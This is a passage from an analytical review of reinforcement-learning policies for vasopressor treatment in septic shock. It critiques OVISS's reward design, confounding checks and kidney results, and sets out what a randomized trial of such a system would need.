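| Treatments with little precedent | Excluded | Allowed |
| Outside test | 79,073 admissions from one database | 10,217 patients from three databases |
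| Estimate of value | WIS | WIS |
| Comparison of deaths | Dose-gap curve without adjustment for severity | Regression adjusted for recorded severity |
| Checks for hidden confounding | None reported | E-value and falsification tests |

OVISS improves on the 2018 study by using one-hour steps, which separate measurements from treatment better than four-hour steps do. It also uses an adjusted regression instead of a curve that even a useless policy can produce. Because its decision is narrower, it is easier to find patients whose treatment matched the policy.

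The model's recommendations still have limited overlap with the doctors' decisions. Of 2,362 patients who received vasopressin at some point and for whom the model recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. The model would have given vasopressin to 8,884 of the outside patients, while doctors gave it to 3,186, so at least 56% of the outside patients never received the drug even though the model would have given it. The article's main text doesn't report an effective sample size.

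The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a critical-care website, adds that the learning method could choose, without penalty, treatments that doctors had never given in a similar situation. The AI Clinician's rule against rare treatments was safer in this respect. The review also notes that the team capped very large weights in the regression and asks how many were affected, because capping makes estimates more stable but can bias them.

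#### The reward

According to The Bottom Line, the OVISS reward function subtracts 20 points if the patient dies and adds 1 point for every hour the patient survives. It also adds 3 points if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours, and 1 point each if lactate falls, low blood pressure recovers or the norepinephrine dose comes down.

According to the review, without discounting, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours and one who dies after 44 hours both score 24 from survival alone. The same scheme gives a patient who dies after 120 hours a higher score than one who recovers after 48. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who dies still scores higher, at about 64 compared with 38.

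The reward may also favour vasopressin for reasons unrelated to survival. Suppose the woman with pneumonia is on norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min, and vasopressin lets her doctor lower the dose to 0.08 without changing her blood pressure. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so her score falls from 9 to 8. The model gains 3 points for the lower score and 1 for the lower norepinephrine dose, even though her illness may not have improved. The AI Clinician's survival-only reward avoided this problem.

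Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a reward in which short-term gains can never outweigh a death. The OVISS team's existing checks show that the result depends on the design. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the team gave every part of the reward equal weight, or when it used two-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.11).

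#### Confounding and patient selection

The OVISS data omit the source of infection and when doctors removed it. Murray and colleagues add antibiotics and culture results to the list of missing factors. For a common outcome such as death in this group, the usual calculation of an E-value first takes the square root of the odds ratio to approximate a relative risk, here 0.90. Its inverse, RR = 1.11, goes into

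E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

which gives 1.46, the published value. A hidden factor that raised both the chance of matching the model and the chance of survival by 46% could therefore explain the whole association. Applied to the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the same formula gives 1.27. A factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain, and prompt control of the infection could plausibly be that strong.

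The team also ran two falsification tests, which look for associations that should not exist. One replaced the outcome with whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. The other tested a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after onset. Neither showed a significant association, but the intervals for the odds ratios (0.94 to 1.44 and 0.94 to 1.30) both include 1.23, an effect as large as the main result of 0.81 but in the opposite direction. The tests could therefore have missed a distortion of that size.

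The apparent benefit for the kidneys deserves more suspicion. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation had 53% lower odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 0.49. That interval looks too narrow. Fewer than 2,000 outside patients received such treatment, and even if they were split evenly between the two groups, a simple comparison would give an interval of about 0.43 to 0.51. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, a study of patients with liver cirrhosis, used the same two public databases and found a pooled odds ratio of 1.30 (95% interval 0.84 to 2.01). Cirrhosis patients may respond differently, but their results do not support a large benefit.

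Murray and colleagues also doubt that septic shock can be reliably identified in MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD. The study's data partly support this doubt, since median lactate at the onset of shock was 1.8 mmol/L in both databases and the definition requires more than 2. Some of these values may have been measured shortly before onset, but many patients may not have met the definition.

#### Reactions from doctors

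The ESICM commentary called the study "outstanding and well-designed" and said it supported earlier, individualized use of vasopressin. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians, but she took it as evidence that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes. That conclusion is too strong for an observational study. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* reports that a different analysis of large public databases suggested that the severity of shock when doctors start vasopressin matters more than the exact timing.

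Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison. One took effect only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, which is later than in current practice. A threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min would have been a fairer test of whether the model adds anything to a rule that doctors can remember.

### What an adequate trial would need

Kalimouttou and colleagues write that their model needs randomized trials before it can be used at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce it in real clinical settings. Other researchers continue to publish new policies with evidence from old patient records. The November 2026 study *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports a doubly robust value 0.214 higher than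 the doctors' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), again using MIMIC-III patients.

Before a large trial, researchers would normally run small studies like the Imperial group's planned XP1 and XP2. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers this early clinical stage. Researchers who follow it report how doctors used the system, how often they agreed with it, and any errors, harms or software changes during the study. Following the guideline makes a study easier to judge but doesn't show that the system works.

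In a trial of the AI Clinician, the control group should receive usual care in the same hospitals over the same period. A third group, treated by a simple rule that gives similar average doses, would show whether any benefit comes from tailoring treatment to each patient or from a general shift towards vasopressors. If the same doctors treat every group, they may learn from the software and change how they treat control patients. Assigning each intensive-care unit to a single group avoids this, but patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial needs more patients. With 100 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, it would need about twice as many as a trial that randomised patients individually.

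**Outcome.** Mortality at 90 days is the outcome the AI Clinician was meant to improve, and it leaves little room for judgement by doctors who know which treatment the patient received. Days alive and out of hospital can require fewer patients. Peake and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 7 days and expected a standard deviation of 31, so the basic calculation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 31² / 7² ≈ 412 per group

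The sample size of 1,000 includes allowances for the outcome's uneven distribution and for patients lost to follow-up. The median number of days can hide a modest change in mortality when most patients survive.

The number of patients needed for a trial depends heavily on the expected benefit. The next table assumes a 90% chance of detecting the difference between two equal groups, with patients assigned individually.

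| Expected effect on mortality | Source of the expectation | Total patients |
|---|---|---|
| 21.6% to 7.8% | AI Clinician's 2018 values without discounting | About 270 |
| 40.6% to 35.6% | Rough conversion of the OVISS result | About 4,000 |
| 13.7% to 10.1% | Upper estimate for the 2017 forerunner | About 3,400 |
| 16.4% to 14.4% | A modest gain among the eRI patients | About 13,700 |

If the 2018 values were right, a trial smaller than CENSER would probably detect the benefit. Detecting a more plausible gain of 2 percentage points would require a trial more than eight times the size of CLOVERS.

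Doctors must be able to reject any dose, and the software should record what they gave instead and why. The main analysis should still count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to. Leaving out patients whose doctors rejected the advice would reintroduce confounding, because doctors would reject it more often for unusual or very sick patients. Overrides also dilute the effect. If they halved a 2-point benefit, the trial would need about 56,000 patients instead of 13,700. Researchers could reduce the dilution by enrolling only patients for whom the policy's advice differs clearly from the doctor's plan.

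An independent committee should review deaths and serious harms at planned points in the trial, as one did after the first 500 patients in ARISE FLUIDS. If the policy recommends more vasopressor, the harms to watch for include lost blood supply to the fingers or gut and dangerous heart rhythms. Stopping the trial early should require a stricter threshold than the usual 5% level, because testing five times at that level would produce a false positive about 14% of the time. Researchers should also fix the software version in advance and define which faults, such as missing blood pressure readings or a sudden run of extreme doses, require switching the software off.
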